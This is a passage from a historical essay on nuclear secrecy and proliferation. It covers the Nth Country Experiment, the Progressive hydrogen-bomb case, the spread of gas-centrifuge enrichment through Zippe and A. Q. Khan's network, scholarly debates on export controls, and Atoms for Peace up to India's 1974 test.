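Later accounts have made them sound less qualified than they were. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists introduced *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003) by saying the three had "no nuclear knowledge". They knew almost nothing about weapons, but Dobson had written his thesis on the decay of atomic nuclei and Selden had taken a course in experimental nuclear physics. At a briefing, someone asked whether any three physicists could have done it. Frank thought not, because Livermore hired selectively and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

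### What the experiment left out

The bomb existed only on paper. Livermore told the physicists to assume that any material could be made into any shape, which removed the practical problems that had troubled the British and Soviet teams. The exercise also left out the production of fissile material. Another member of the laboratory separately estimated the cost of a small programme and found that producing the plutonium was the main expense. A reactor and its associated plants would cost about $60 million to build, and running them would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year, far more than the wages of three physicists.

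The help with calculations and experiments is another reason for caution. The staff who provided it used only unclassified methods, but they were experts at one of the world's leading weapons laboratories. A new nuclear state would have had to find or train such people, and they might have made mistakes that Livermore's staff did not.

Some of the rules made the task harder than it would have been for a real government. Frank thought the physicists lacked the vital experience of explaining and defending their ideas to a larger group of equally talented colleagues. They spent a lot of time wording their requests, and at first put some off for fear of looking foolish. A national project would also have had more than three people. The experiment therefore probably made designing a bomb on paper look harder than it is, and it left out most of the work of making one.

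Alex Wellerstein doubts that the design would have worked well. In *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (Wellerstein, 2012), he argued that the only evidence of success was Dobson's memory of Frank's remark. Eby and Germain had found that the laboratory's more detailed calculations disagreed with two of the physicists' figures, and they called confidence in the expected yield "unwarranted". Government censors have removed the figures. Wellerstein also points out that the three had no test explosions to check their calculations against. His hunch was that their bomb would have yielded no more than a few kilotons, compared with about 15 at Hiroshima.

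The papers released in 2025 weaken his claim that there was no evidence. Frank told officials with access to the secret results that the experiment had succeeded, and he was a better judge than the physicists. But nothing yet released gives the yield or explains what Frank counted as success. A bomb could explode with militarily useful force and still fall well short of its designers' prediction, so Frank and the two reviewers may all have been right. The experiment is good evidence that able physicists could arrive at a plausible first design without secret documents, but not that they could have built a bomb or that just anyone could have designed one.

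### Howard Morland and the hydrogen bomb

The idea behind the hydrogen bomb, which Teller and Ulam had in 1951, was harder to work out. By the late 1970s, five countries had such bombs, but nobody had published a correct account of the idea. Howard Morland, an anti-nuclear activist and freelance journalist with little training in physics, set out to explain how the weapon worked.

In *The Holocaust Bomb*, Morland (1999) recalls that he first wanted only a diagram of the hydrogen bomb for a slide show. He planned to label each part with the logo of the company that made it, to introduce his audience to the weapons industry. He had already begun when he read in a book by Herbert York that the central idea was still secret, and he was sceptical. He collected encyclopedia articles on the bomb and found conflicting explanations, some of which might be right.

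Teller had written one of the articles and Hans Bethe another. Their texts were vague and the captions were misleading, but the drawings, which the two men had allegedly not supplied, revealed part of the answer. Morland took a few more months to work out the rest. According to Wilson, he also interviewed weapons scientists. Like the physicists at Livermore, Morland had to recognise which public information mattered, but he had the extra problem that some of it was wrong.

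The Progressive, a left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, commissioned an article from Morland. He and its editors, Erwin Knoll and Samuel Day, believed that secrecy kept citizens out of decisions about nuclear weapons, and that preventing proliferation depended on controlling materials, not information. They were also willing to provoke a test of the secrecy law. Morland carried a 1970 report by a Defense Department task force, which thought classified information was unlikely to stay secure for even five years.

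### The injunction

On 27 February 1979 Day sent the manuscript to the Department of Energy to check its technical accuracy. Officials replied that a significant part was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and on 8 March the government sued. Robert Warren, a federal judge, temporarily blocked publication the next day. He said he would want to think long and hard before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda.

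Government lawyers had to explain how Morland, who had no access to secrets, could have written one. They relied on a reading of the Atomic Energy Act known as "born secret" or "born classified". According to an article in the New York Law Journal, they argued that some of the data might be Morland's "original work product", but that this would not change its legal status. They also argued that public facts could become secret when an author put them together.

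It makes some sense to treat a collection of public facts as secret, because selecting the right facts is part of the work of designing a weapon. The Department of Energy still withholds the list of unclassified publications that the Livermore physicists used, presumably because it would save a reader much searching. But the argument is awkward to apply to private citizens. An author who reasons correctly from library books can break the law and cannot check beforehand, because the correct answer is itself secret.

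In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the judge reasoned that a hydrogen bomb required a large industry and many skilled people, so the article was not a do-it-yourself guide. But he found that it contained vital ideas that were not public and could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys". For comparison, he cited the French physicists of the late 1930s, who for about a year failed to take full account of how neutrons multiply in a chain reaction. Once somebody has the basic idea, he wrote, the rest may follow easily. Soviet experience supports his view, since Yakov Zeldovich overlooked the key idea in Fuchs's report and his team lost years to a dead end.

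Warren's argument from what he called the "disparity of risk" was less convincing. A later court could correct a mistaken ruling against the magazine, which would infringe the freedom of the press, but nobody could correct the "thermonuclear annihilation for us all" that might follow a mistaken ruling against the government. He was right that publication could not be undone. But a country that saved some time by reading the article would still have to build the bomb and then use it, or provoke someone else to use one, before anything like annihilation followed. Warren did not estimate how likely this was, and without such an estimate a government could use the same reasoning to suppress almost any new information about weapons.

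Warren was reluctant to issue a preliminary injunction, which he believed would be the first of its kind in American history. The Federation of American Scientists had urged both sides to settle out of court and warned that other subjects, such as recombinant DNA, might one day raise the same problem. Warren offered the two sides a panel of five mediators, including weapons scientists and journalists. They did not agree to it, and he issued the injunction on 26 March. A newspaper report of the time, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, adds that he ordered the magazine to account for every copy and to keep all its notes in a safe place.

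### How the government confirmed the secret

To stop the article, the government had to argue that Morland's account was correct. Bethe stated under oath that the manuscript described the essential design and operation of hydrogen bombs. Warren then declared in a public ruling that no other public source correctly described the type of design used in American weapons. Before the lawsuit, someone comparing encyclopedias would have found several explanations and had little reason to prefer one. Readers could learn from the case that Morland had found the correct explanation in sources like these, and that it was worth looking for.

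When Day asked officials to check the article's accuracy, any correction would have improved it and any objection would have confirmed it. They could have refused to comment and let the magazine print it. The article would then have been one of several conflicting theories, and its writer was unknown and knew little physics. This would probably have protected the secret better than a famous trial, but the officials believed the law required them to act, and critics would have blamed them if another country had used the article.

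The lawsuit also encouraged other people to look for the secret. Physicists at the government's Argonne laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn, pointing out published sources that revealed it. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, the Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers then published it. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found reports on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where somebody had put them by mistake. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, but in June he refused. The government classified his opinion and barred the defendants from reading it.

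Charles Hansen, a Californian who collected information about nuclear weapons, wrote his own account of the secret in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter, and others were threatening to, so the government dropped its case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979) dismissed the case on 1 October, and the magazine published Morland's article unchanged in its November issue.

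Because the government withdrew, no higher court decided whether Congress can make a private person's idea secret from the moment they have it. This may have suited both sides. The government kept a law that the Supreme Court might have struck down, and many journalists had feared the magazine would lose and leave the press with a damaging precedent. The First Amendment Encyclopedia describes Warren's opinion as a continuing precedent. Lawyers can cite it, but a trial court's opinion does not bind other judges.

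### Did publication help anyone build a hydrogen bomb?

No country is known to have used the article. Morland observes that more than 20 years later the same five countries were the only acknowledged owners of hydrogen bombs, and concludes that the government's witnesses were wrong about the danger. This is reasonable evidence against their prediction of immediate harm, but weaker evidence that the information had no value, because few other countries could have built a hydrogen bomb. India said in 1998 that it had tested one, though some experts doubt that it fully worked, and North Korea made the same claim in 2017. Nobody outside those programmes can say whether their designers learned anything from the trial or the article.

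The physicist Freeman Dyson first told Morland that millions of people would suffer because of his irresponsibility. In a 1984 book, Dyson changed his mind and suggested that publication had helped, since weapons design without mysteries would no longer attract first-rate scientists. He also thought it "probably no coincidence" that the number of nuclear powers had stopped growing when the secrets came out. The number had not in fact stopped growing, since South Africa and Pakistan were developing atomic bombs in those years and both succeeded. And even if brilliant scientists find the work dull, a government can recruit competent engineers to copy an established kind of weapon.

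### What secrecy cost

Classification also obstructed civilian research. In 1969 Keith Brueckner, a physicist working with the Michigan company KMS Industries, proposed a way to produce fusion energy with lasers. The Atomic Energy Commission treated much of the proposal as Restricted Data because the physics overlapped with that of the hydrogen bomb, so KMS could not pursue it freely. In 1971 the commission let the company continue with its own money and under government security rules. In 1974 KMS reported fusion in a fuel pellet compressed by a laser, ahead of the government's laboratories.

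Officials had some reason to be suspicious, since Brueckner had advised the commission and seen classified work, so they could not easily tell which ideas were his own. The delay probably did not deprive the world of fusion power. KMS produced only a tiny amount of energy, and even a much larger government laser did not get more energy out of a pellet than it put in until 2022. But the case shows how hard it was for a company to raise money and claim patents in a field where officials might declare its results secret. Wilson mentions the same difficulty for firms working on centrifuges.

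Officials also classified more than they needed to. For example, in the report on the Nth Country Experiment briefings, the Department of Energy's censors may have removed the fact that the physicists chose implosion over a gun-type bomb, although the department had already released a discussion of that choice in another report. The National Security Archive has appealed. Such a deletion protects nothing and makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the other deletions are justified.

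Some of the excess secrecy hid information of strong public interest. Wilson notes that about a fifth of American nuclear tests went unannounced until after the Cold War. Activists then had to press the government to admit how much its weapons programme had harmed the environment and people's health. In 1972 President Nixon had forbidden officials to use secrecy to conceal errors or avoid embarrassment. Harris reports that the largest change came only after Hazel O'Leary took charge of the Department of Energy in 1993. Under her, the department declassified more than it and its predecessors had in all the years before. Later officials soon reversed much of this openness in the name of non-proliferation.

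Wellerstein thinks secrecy has also weakened public debate. In an interview reported by The National Interest, he said people feel they are "straying into a dangerous zone" when they discuss nuclear weapons. They therefore say too little about questions such as whether a president alone should be able to order a nuclear attack, and whether the United States should ever strike first. Morland saw a similar effect among experts, because only those who knew the hydrogen bomb secret could expect anyone to take their opinions seriously.

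None of these questions requires knowledge of bomb design. Warren was right that citizens could argue about hydrogen bombs without technical details, and Morland could have used a much rougher diagram to show which companies made which parts. Debate suffered because the whole subject was treated as forbidden, including facts about tests, costs and accidents that would have helped nobody build a bomb.

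### The case for still protecting designs

Wellerstein said in an interview that secrecy may not do much more than slow proliferation "a little bit", and that it is not clear it does even that well. He prefers controls that would work even if everybody knew how to make a bomb. The National Security Archive agrees that fissile material is the greater obstacle. Even though the Archive exists to get documents released, it still thinks design information deserves special protection.

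Good reasons support both views. The physicists at Livermore were unusually able and had expert help, yet they needed almost three years to produce a design, and they could not reliably predict its yield. Detailed drawings, with measurements from real tests, would have saved them much of the work and removed most of their doubt. Later American weapons also depend on decades of testing, so a beginner could not reproduce them from published physics. The public loses very little when officials withhold such details, and officials cannot take them back if they release them by mistake.

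Terrorism adds to the case, though how much is uncertain. A state can assemble its own team of designers, but a small group might depend on finding somebody else's design. Selden thought that a technically skilled terrorist group with a lot of resources could build a bomb. But the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) cites the political scientist John Mueller's observation that Al-Qaeda reportedly budgeted only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction, most of it for chemical weapons. Such a group would also need fissile material, which it could hardly produce itself.

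These arguments support secrecy about drawings, test data and computer programs, but not government claims over ideas that private citizens work out unaided. The government cannot enforce such claims without confirming that the ideas are correct. Secrecy would also have done little to stop a determined state in the 1960s, because a government that could afford a reactor and the plants to go with it could also afford the physicists.

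## The spread of the gas centrifuge, 1944–2004

Three physicists at Livermore could design a bomb on paper in the 1960s, but a country that wanted to build one still had to produce the fissile material. Enriching uranium had required enormous plants during the war, and few governments could have afforded similar ones. The gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that needs far less space and electricity, eventually allowed much smaller countries to enrich uranium.

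Operators turn uranium into a gas and feed it into a spinning cylinder. The molecules containing uranium-238 are slightly heavier and tend to move towards the wall, leaving more of the uranium-235 near the middle. One machine enriches the gas only a little, so operators connect many of them in a "cascade", in which each group passes its product to the next. Centrifuges can make both the slightly enriched uranium that power companies need for their reactors and the highly enriched uranium that bomb-makers need.

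*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a comparison by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear security specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that illustrates the change. The gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak, covered 44 acres under one roof, and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. The comparison somewhat overstates the centrifuge's advantage, because the Americans built Oak Ridge to supply more than one bomb a year. But a newcomer may want only a few bombs, and gaseous diffusion was very hard to do cheaply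 on a small scale.

### Why the Americans gave up on it

In 1919 Francis Aston and Frederick Lindemann, the Oxford physicist to whom Szilard later wrote about secrecy, suggested separating isotopes in a centrifuge. Several people tried and failed. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) credits the first success to Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia, who separated the isotopes of chlorine in 1934. His method was an early favourite when the United States began looking for ways to enrich uranium. In 1941 it received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion, according to *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012), an article about Kemp's research.

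Beams's machines separated uranium isotopes but broke down after short runs. According to the Nuclear Museum, the army stopped supporting the work in January 1944, and Oak Ridge went ahead with other methods.

Kemp argues that Beams could have succeeded with the technology of the time, because the changes that later made centrifuges reliable were ordinary engineering, most of it dating from around 1900. Wellerstein points out that the Manhattan Project's managers funded several enrichment methods at once but usually left each one to a single laboratory under one eminent scientist. This protected the project if a method was unworkable, but not if the chosen scientist failed to develop a method that could have worked.

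Dropping the centrifuge was a reasonable decision in 1944, when Groves wanted a bomb before the war ended and had other methods further along. The Americans made a worse decision afterwards, when they took the wartime failure as proof that centrifuges were not worth pursuing. According to *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp, 2009), they decided that the machines could not compete with their existing diffusion plants. Five years later, American spies learned that the Soviet Union had made important progress on centrifuges.

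### Prisoners solve the problem

German and Austrian specialists whom the Soviet Union had captured at the end of the war did much of this work. One group worked in a former sanatorium at Sinop, on the Black Sea coast of Georgia, where the German physicist Max Steenbeck led the centrifuge research. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian, carried out many of the experiments.

By 1955 the group had overcome the main mechanical problems. Broad (2004), in *Who Invented the Centrifuge?*, writes that there was "no flash of insight", only gradual advances. That year a prisoner who had returned from Sinop told the CIA that one of the Germans there doubted anyone would ever use centrifuges on an industrial scale. The report is in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). Soviet engineers took over the design and developed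 it for industrial use.

The Soviet Union released Zippe in the summer of 1956. American intelligence officers found him, and early in 1957 he gave the Atomic Energy Commission a full briefing in Washington. The following year the commission recruited him to reproduce his Soviet machine at the University of Virginia, where Beams still worked. He rebuilt it from memory, and it was simpler and more reliable than anything the Americans or West Germans were developing.

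The Soviet government had lost the secret when experienced people went home, just as the United States had lost some of its knowledge to Britain in 1946. The Americans then did little to keep the knowledge secret. Much of Zippe's work in Virginia was unclassified, partly because his German employer and the university had agreed to exchange results. Visitors from companies and from the British atomic authority toured the laboratory, and copies of his reports reached other countries.

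The commission also wanted to know how easily others could repeat the work. It paid Union Carbide, which managed the Oak Ridge laboratory, to build improved machines and run them as a cascade. According to Kemp's history, which the National Security Archive quotes, a team of no more than 15 people learned to make every component and within 15 months had a cascade that worked well. The team had Zippe's results and Oak Ridge's workshops, so its speed is a poor guide to what an isolated country could do. Still, centrifuge engineers could gain practical skill faster than weapons designers, because they could test a machine, break it and try again without setting off a bomb.

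### The warnings of 1960

American officials began restricting centrifuges before they knew how well the machines could work. In 1954 Brazil tried to buy three small centrifuges from a firm in West Germany, which was still under Allied occupation. Brazil secretly sent three chemists to learn from Wilhelm Groth, a veteran of the German wartime project, while Admiral Alvaro Alberto openly asked James Conant, now the American high commissioner, to approve the sale (Burr, 2015). The State Department called the sale "contrary to U.S. interests", and the Allies refused permission. Brazil got the centrifuges a few years later, when West Germany could make its own decisions. By 1960 the machines were somewhat obsolete, and would have taken many years to enrich enough uranium for a bomb.

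Zippe's results made the danger look much greater. In February 1960 analysts at Union Carbide reported that it "would not be too difficult" to build a small secret plant that could supply a few bombs. They estimated how long this would take three classes of country, and revised their figures in 1964 after the experiments at Oak Ridge.

| Type of country, with examples | Estimate in 1960 | Estimate in 1964 |
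|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial: West Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years, or 5 with some knowledge of American work |
| Intermediate: Israel, Brazil | 6.5 years | 9 years, or 7 with some knowledge of American work |
| Little industry: Egypt, Cuba (1960); Egypt, Peru, Pakistan (1964) | 8 years, with help from an industrial country | 9 years, with foreign advisers, equipment and knowledge of American work |

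The analysts had thus become more cautious about how quickly a country could succeed by itself, but they still expected it to hide the plant easily. In 1961 A. E. Cameron, a chemist at Oak Ridge, considered how inspectors might enforce a ban on producing fissile material. He thought their chances of finding a centrifuge plant were "very poor" if its builders meant to conceal it.

Older methods of making bomb fuel were easier to detect. Wellerstein retells a story from the CIA's journal about a photograph in a Soviet magazine of an electrical control room near Sverdlovsk. Analysts spent months matching the switchboard to known power lines and factories, and noticed that a great deal of electricity was going somewhere they could not identify. This discovery led them to an unknown gaseous diffusion plant. Reactors that made plutonium gave off a gas that aircraft could collect far away. A centrifuge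 plant used little power and released almost nothing, so analysts had little hope of finding one by either method.

### A secret shared by four governments

John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and Christian Herter, the secretary of state, decided to try secrecy. They had little choice but to involve other countries, because West Germany had the most extensive programme then known in the West, the Netherlands also had a good one, and both were unclassified. McCone told Congress that controlling the secret might be almost impossible, but that "it is worth trying". Senator Clinton Anderson asked how secret it could be if the Russians knew it, and McCone thought this a fair question.

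The officials discussed other approaches. McCone suggested selling reactor fuel so cheaply that other countries would have no commercial reason to make their own, though this would not have deterred a government that wanted bombs. Arthur Hartman of the State Department preferred to put enrichment under international control or under Euratom, the European atomic energy community. He thought national secrecy would make people suspect West Germany of military research, and that German industry might see it as an attempt to protect America's monopoly on reactor fuel and tell both governments "to go to hell".

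In July 1960 an American team visited Bonn, The Hague and London. The Germans were more willing to restrict information than the team expected, but their law did not let them classify what the British or Dutch left public. The British, who had already classified their own work, thought that enough was in print for someone to build an inefficient plant. Jacob Kistemaker, the head of the Dutch project, had told the Americans earlier in the trip that the Germans had published a great deal but not their practical know-how, and that this might be the part worth protecting. The Americans repeated his point to the British. It was sound, but it meant that the governments could hope to protect only later improvements and some of the experience of making the machines, not the basic idea.

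By early 1961 all four governments had informally agreed to classify new developments, in what officials called a "gentlemen's agreement". Wellerstein writes that American classification left Europeans with more freedom, but Burr shows that this imbalance was fairly brief.

The negotiations also drew attention to the centrifuge. Somebody leaked them to a trade magazine that summer, and the Germans were furious. In October the New York Times reported on its front page that a cheaper way to the bomb threatened arms control, and that the United States had asked for secrecy. Time's *Atoms at Retail* quoted Senator Albert Gore as saying that weapons material was now within reach "of not just a few but of many nations". By trying to hide the method, officials showed the world that it was worth having, as happened again in the Progressive case 19 years later.

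Even so, the improved machines stayed secret for some time. At the end of 1966, only about 600 US government and contractor employees had clearance for centrifuge work, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion. An Atomic Energy Commission task force recommended keeping the restrictions but could not rule out that a country might make significant progress using unclassified information. Neither Burr's documents nor later histories show how many governments the agreement delayed.

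### Khan takes the designs to Pakistan

The Netherlands, West Germany and Britain set up the Urenco consortium in the early 1970s to combine their centrifuge work and sell enriched uranium for power reactors. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Europe, joined one of its Dutch contractors in 1972. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* dates his access to classified designs to 1974, when he was working at UCN, Urenco's Dutch partner, which had asked him to help translate German documents.

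India had tested a nuclear explosive in May of that year, and Khan offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. He copied designs and noted which firms supplied Urenco. The Dutch became suspicious and moved him to less sensitive work, and at the end of 1975 he left for Pakistan. Ruud Lubbers, then the economics minister, later said that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan because it wanted to watch him. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the conviction on procedural grounds.

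The gentlemen's agreement had kept the later designs out of the journals, but a civilian industry still had to let workers see them. Khan exploited that access, as Fuchs had at Los Alamos, although a commercial firm had less reason than a wartime weapons laboratory to suspect its staff.

To make use of the designs, Khan also needed metals, parts and machine tools. He knew where to buy them, and his agents ordered them from Western companies through a network of front firms. Many of the goods had ordinary industrial uses, so customs officers could not easily tell what they were for. Within a few years he was building a secret enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. The United States tried to slow the project, but only half-heartedly, according to the National Security Archive, because Washington wanted Pakistan's help in the Cold War.

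By most accounts, Pakistan could make weapons-grade uranium by the mid-1980s, roughly nine years after Khan's return. This is close to Union Carbide's 1964 estimate, which put Pakistan among the countries that would need foreign advisers, knowledge and equipment, all of which Khan brought.

### From buying to selling

Once Khan's suppliers knew how to obtain centrifuge parts for Pakistan, they could obtain them for other customers. Iran received its first designs and components in 1987, and a later batch in the 1990s included a more advanced type of machine. Khan's agents approached Iraq in 1990, but Iraqi officials feared a trap and declined. North Korea also became a customer, and Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, later wrote that Khan had sent it nearly two dozen centrifuges.

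Libya placed the largest order in the late 1990s. It wanted a complete enrichment plant with about 10,000 machines, and Khan's network arranged for workshops in several countries to make the parts. Some of the manufacturers apparently did not know what they were making. The network also gave Libya drawings of a bomb, which seem to have come originally from China.

In October 2003 American, British, German and Italian officials diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, was already negotiating with Britain and the United States, and in December he agreed to give up his nuclear programme. In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television. He said he had acted without his government's authority, and Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Many outside Pakistan doubt that he could have shipped such equipment for years without help from the army,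 and the government never let foreign investigators question him directly.

Breaking up the network did not recover what it had sold. The Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*, a reprint of a March 2004 newspaper article, quotes David Albright, who ran an arms control institute in Washington. He warned that a country could buy the necessary goods unnoticed and end up with a small plant that was "very hard to find". Iran had kept its programme secret for more than 15 years before outsiders revealed it in 2002. In 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern centrifuge hall it had built at a site that satellites regularly photographed.

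### A civilian plant with military uses

Centrifuge plants posed a risk even when they were open to inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors civilian nuclear sites through safeguards, a system of inspection and accounting meant to detect any diversion of material to weapons in time for other governments to respond. Wood and colleagues point out that a country can convert a centrifuge plant from making reactor fuel to making weapons material so quickly that inspectors might raise the alarm too late. A plant large enough to fuel one commercial reactor could produce enough material for dozens of bombs a year.

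Governments could not simply forbid new enrichment plants, because a country with reactors can say that it wants a reliable supply of fuel. Buying enriched uranium abroad is usually cheaper, but even if making it at home cost three times as much, nuclear electricity would become less than 10 per cent more expensive. A government might well pay that as insurance against an embargo. The Acheson–Lilienthal board had feared this ambiguity about a plant's purpose in 1946, when enrichment plants were still too large for most countries to consider.

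### Kemp's twenty countries

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) concluded that nearly any state could make a basic centrifuge without foreign assistance or materials that exporters could control. He based this on the history of centrifuge work in 20 countries and on formerly secret British and American studies. Kemp argued that it was therefore wrong to blame proliferation on theft and smuggling, as Khan's story had made it natural to do.

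In Kemp's account, the basic design of the centrifuge had stayed much the same since the 1960s, while ordinary engineering, machine tools and education had improved in most countries. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. His research included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, among them Pakistan and Iran.

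Accounts of his count differ slightly. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 countries built enrichment facilities without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) says that 14 succeeded with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", which may be a different test. By either count, most of the countries did not need a supplier like Khan.

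Kemp therefore wanted governments to rely less on supply-side controls, which deny technology or material, and to give more attention to why countries want bombs. He did not propose abolishing the controls. They make a country spend time solving problems on its own, can keep it from acquiring high-performance machines, and obstruct other routes to fissile material.

The count is good evidence that stopping exports will not stop the spread of centrifuges, but it is easy to overinterpret. The countries that developed centrifuges alone included Sweden and Italy, whose engineers had advantages that many developing countries lack. A few machines running in a laboratory are also far short of a plant that can enrich enough uranium for a bomb. Most of these countries never tried to build such a plant, so we cannot tell from their records how long it would have taken them.

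Countries that built centrifuges "without outside help" had no foreign adviser or supplier, but they could learn from published research and did not have to start from nothing, as Beams had. Zippe's reports and other papers were public by the 1960s, and later programmes used them. Mahdi Obeidi, who directed Iraq's centrifuge project, said he got a copy of one report from an Italian who had been on the original mailing list. This strengthens Kemp's case against relying on secrecy now, because nobody can withdraw the papers. It also suggests that the openness of 1958 to 1960 did lasting damage, and that earlier classification might have gained some time.

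### The countries that wanted bombs

The countries seeking weapons fit Kemp's argument less well. Pakistan, Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea all looked abroad for centrifuge technology. Kemp can reply that they bought help because it was available and would have managed without it. This is hard to test for Pakistan because Khan supplied designs, contacts and leadership at the same time.

Iraq's record suggests that foreign help could matter a great deal. Iraq began its centrifuge programme in the summer of 1987 and made little progress until it hired several disaffected German engineers. They helped it build a modified version of an old Urenco machine, which it tested shortly before the Gulf War of January 1991. In less than four years, Iraq had produced a working machine but had not yet built a plant.

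Iran took much longer. It received its first components in 1987 and did not test a complete cascade until April 2006, though it had suspended the work for part of the last few years. Burr reports a disagreement about the value of A. Q. Khan's help. Feroz Khan, a former Pakistani officer who wrote a history of his country's bomb, thinks it gave Iran a head start. Kemp thinks Iran would have done better to develop a simpler machine itself. The long delay gives Kemp's view some support, since Iran struggled to use the designs and parts it had bought. But the delay does not prove that Iranian engineers would have been faster without them, and they did eventually build their industry on the purchased designs.

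Libya had the money and a supplier but failed to build a working enrichment plant. After years of buying, much of its equipment was still in crates when inspectors arrived. It lacked some of the parts that were hardest to make, and it told the IAEA that it had enriched no uranium. The seizure of 2003 stopped one shipment, but Libya also had too few trained engineers to run the plant it had ordered, and ready-made equipment did not make up for the lack of skilled people like those Pakistan had assembled at Kahuta. Libya could not do much with the bomb drawings either.

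### Why badly managed programmes fail

The political scientist Jacques Hymans offered a broader explanation for such failures in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012). By his count, all seven countries that started dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that started later had succeeded when he wrote, and those three took about 17 years. This is surprising if the technology was becoming easier to acquire.

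Hymans attributes the change to management. A bomb project requires many specialists to work together for years, report failures honestly and correct one another. In countries with strong public institutions, political leaders generally leave the scientists enough independence to do this. Dictators in countries with weak institutions tend to set impossible deadlines, reward loyalty, encourage rivalry and punish people who bring bad news. Scientists then hide problems or lose interest in the work. Iraq is his leading example. Buying foreign equipment can make matters worse, because a leader who thinks he can buy a solution has less reason to listen to his own experts.

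Stalin's project obviously doesn't fit this explanation well, since its scientists worked in fear of Beria and still succeeded. But Beria left much of the technical direction to Kurchatov and Khariton, and the Soviet Union had a far larger scientific establishment than Iraq or Libya. The change after 1970 also has other possible causes. American pressure ended the projects in South Korea and Taiwan, and Iraq suffered an Israeli air raid in 1981 and defeat in war in 1991. Hymans's averages combine badly managed projects with projects that foreign governments interrupted.

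Kemp and Hymans agree more than their conclusions suggest, since both think a country's own institutions can hold it back. Kemp said the hard part for a modern government was knowing how to run a research and development programme, and he gave Libya and possibly Iraq as examples of countries that had been held back in this way. He thought such cases were few, while Hymans thinks they are typical of the states that now want bombs. Kemp was also studying centrifuge development, which a small team can do, while Hymans was studying whole weapons programmes, which have to coordinate many such teams.

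Their difference affects how much export controls can achieve. Badly run programmes are the most likely to depend on imported machines, so denying them those machines may stop them or delay them for years. Kemp accepted that controls could worsen a country's internal weaknesses in this way. Controls would have much less effect on a government that let competent engineers spend a few years on a simple machine. Such a government would also be less likely to attract attention by buying abroad.

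## Controls on materials and on motives, 1953–2026

By the 1970s dozens of countries had scientists and engineers who knew enough to work on a bomb, and the United States had openly trained many of them. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons in 2026. Some governments failed to get the fissile material because others would not sell them the means of making it. Many more never tried, or stopped partway, because they decided they were better off without a bomb.

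### Atoms for Peace

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations that what several countries already knew about atomic weapons would eventually reach others, perhaps all others. He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their fissile material to an international agency, which would supply it for electricity, medicine and farming. Governments donated very little, but the agency opened in Vienna in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to promote nuclear energy and inspect its use. Countries would own their reactors and the agency would inspect them, an arrangement the Acheson–Lilienthal board had rejected as unsafe in 1946.

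The American programme, Atoms for Peace, was also meant to win friends and customers before the Soviet Union and Britain did. In 1954 Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act to let private companies own reactors and the government share civilian technology with other countries. The Atomic Energy Commission then declassified much of what it knew about reactors. At a conference in Geneva in August 1955, scientists from more than 70 countries presented over 1,000 papers. Some of the papers described the chemistry of extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, which Groves had kept out of the Smyth Report ten years earlier.

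The United States could not have kept that chemistry to itself for much longer, because French chemists had worked out their own method and also described it at Geneva. Under Atoms for Peace, American laboratories also trained foreign engineers, and American companies exported research reactors with the fuel to run them. In return, the buyers promised to use the reactors and fuel only for peaceful purposes and usually accepted some inspection, which they might not have done if they had built the reactors alone.

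### India's test

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised both countries to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but neither had insisted on inspections. Indian engineers extracted the plutonium in a plant they had built using published chemistry and some advice from an American firm.

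India called the device a "peaceful nuclear explosive". American officials could not easily ridicule this, since their own government had spent years studying whether nuclear explosions could dig canals and release natural gas. A peaceful nuclear explosive relies on the same physics as a bomb, so a promise of peaceful use that did not mention explosions was a weak safeguard.

The extraction plant had been working since the mid-1960s, so India could have tested years earlier than it did. India lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb in 1964, but Indian leaders hesitated for most of a decade. Civilian help made the test possible but did not determine whether or when India would carry it out.

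### The treaty's bargain

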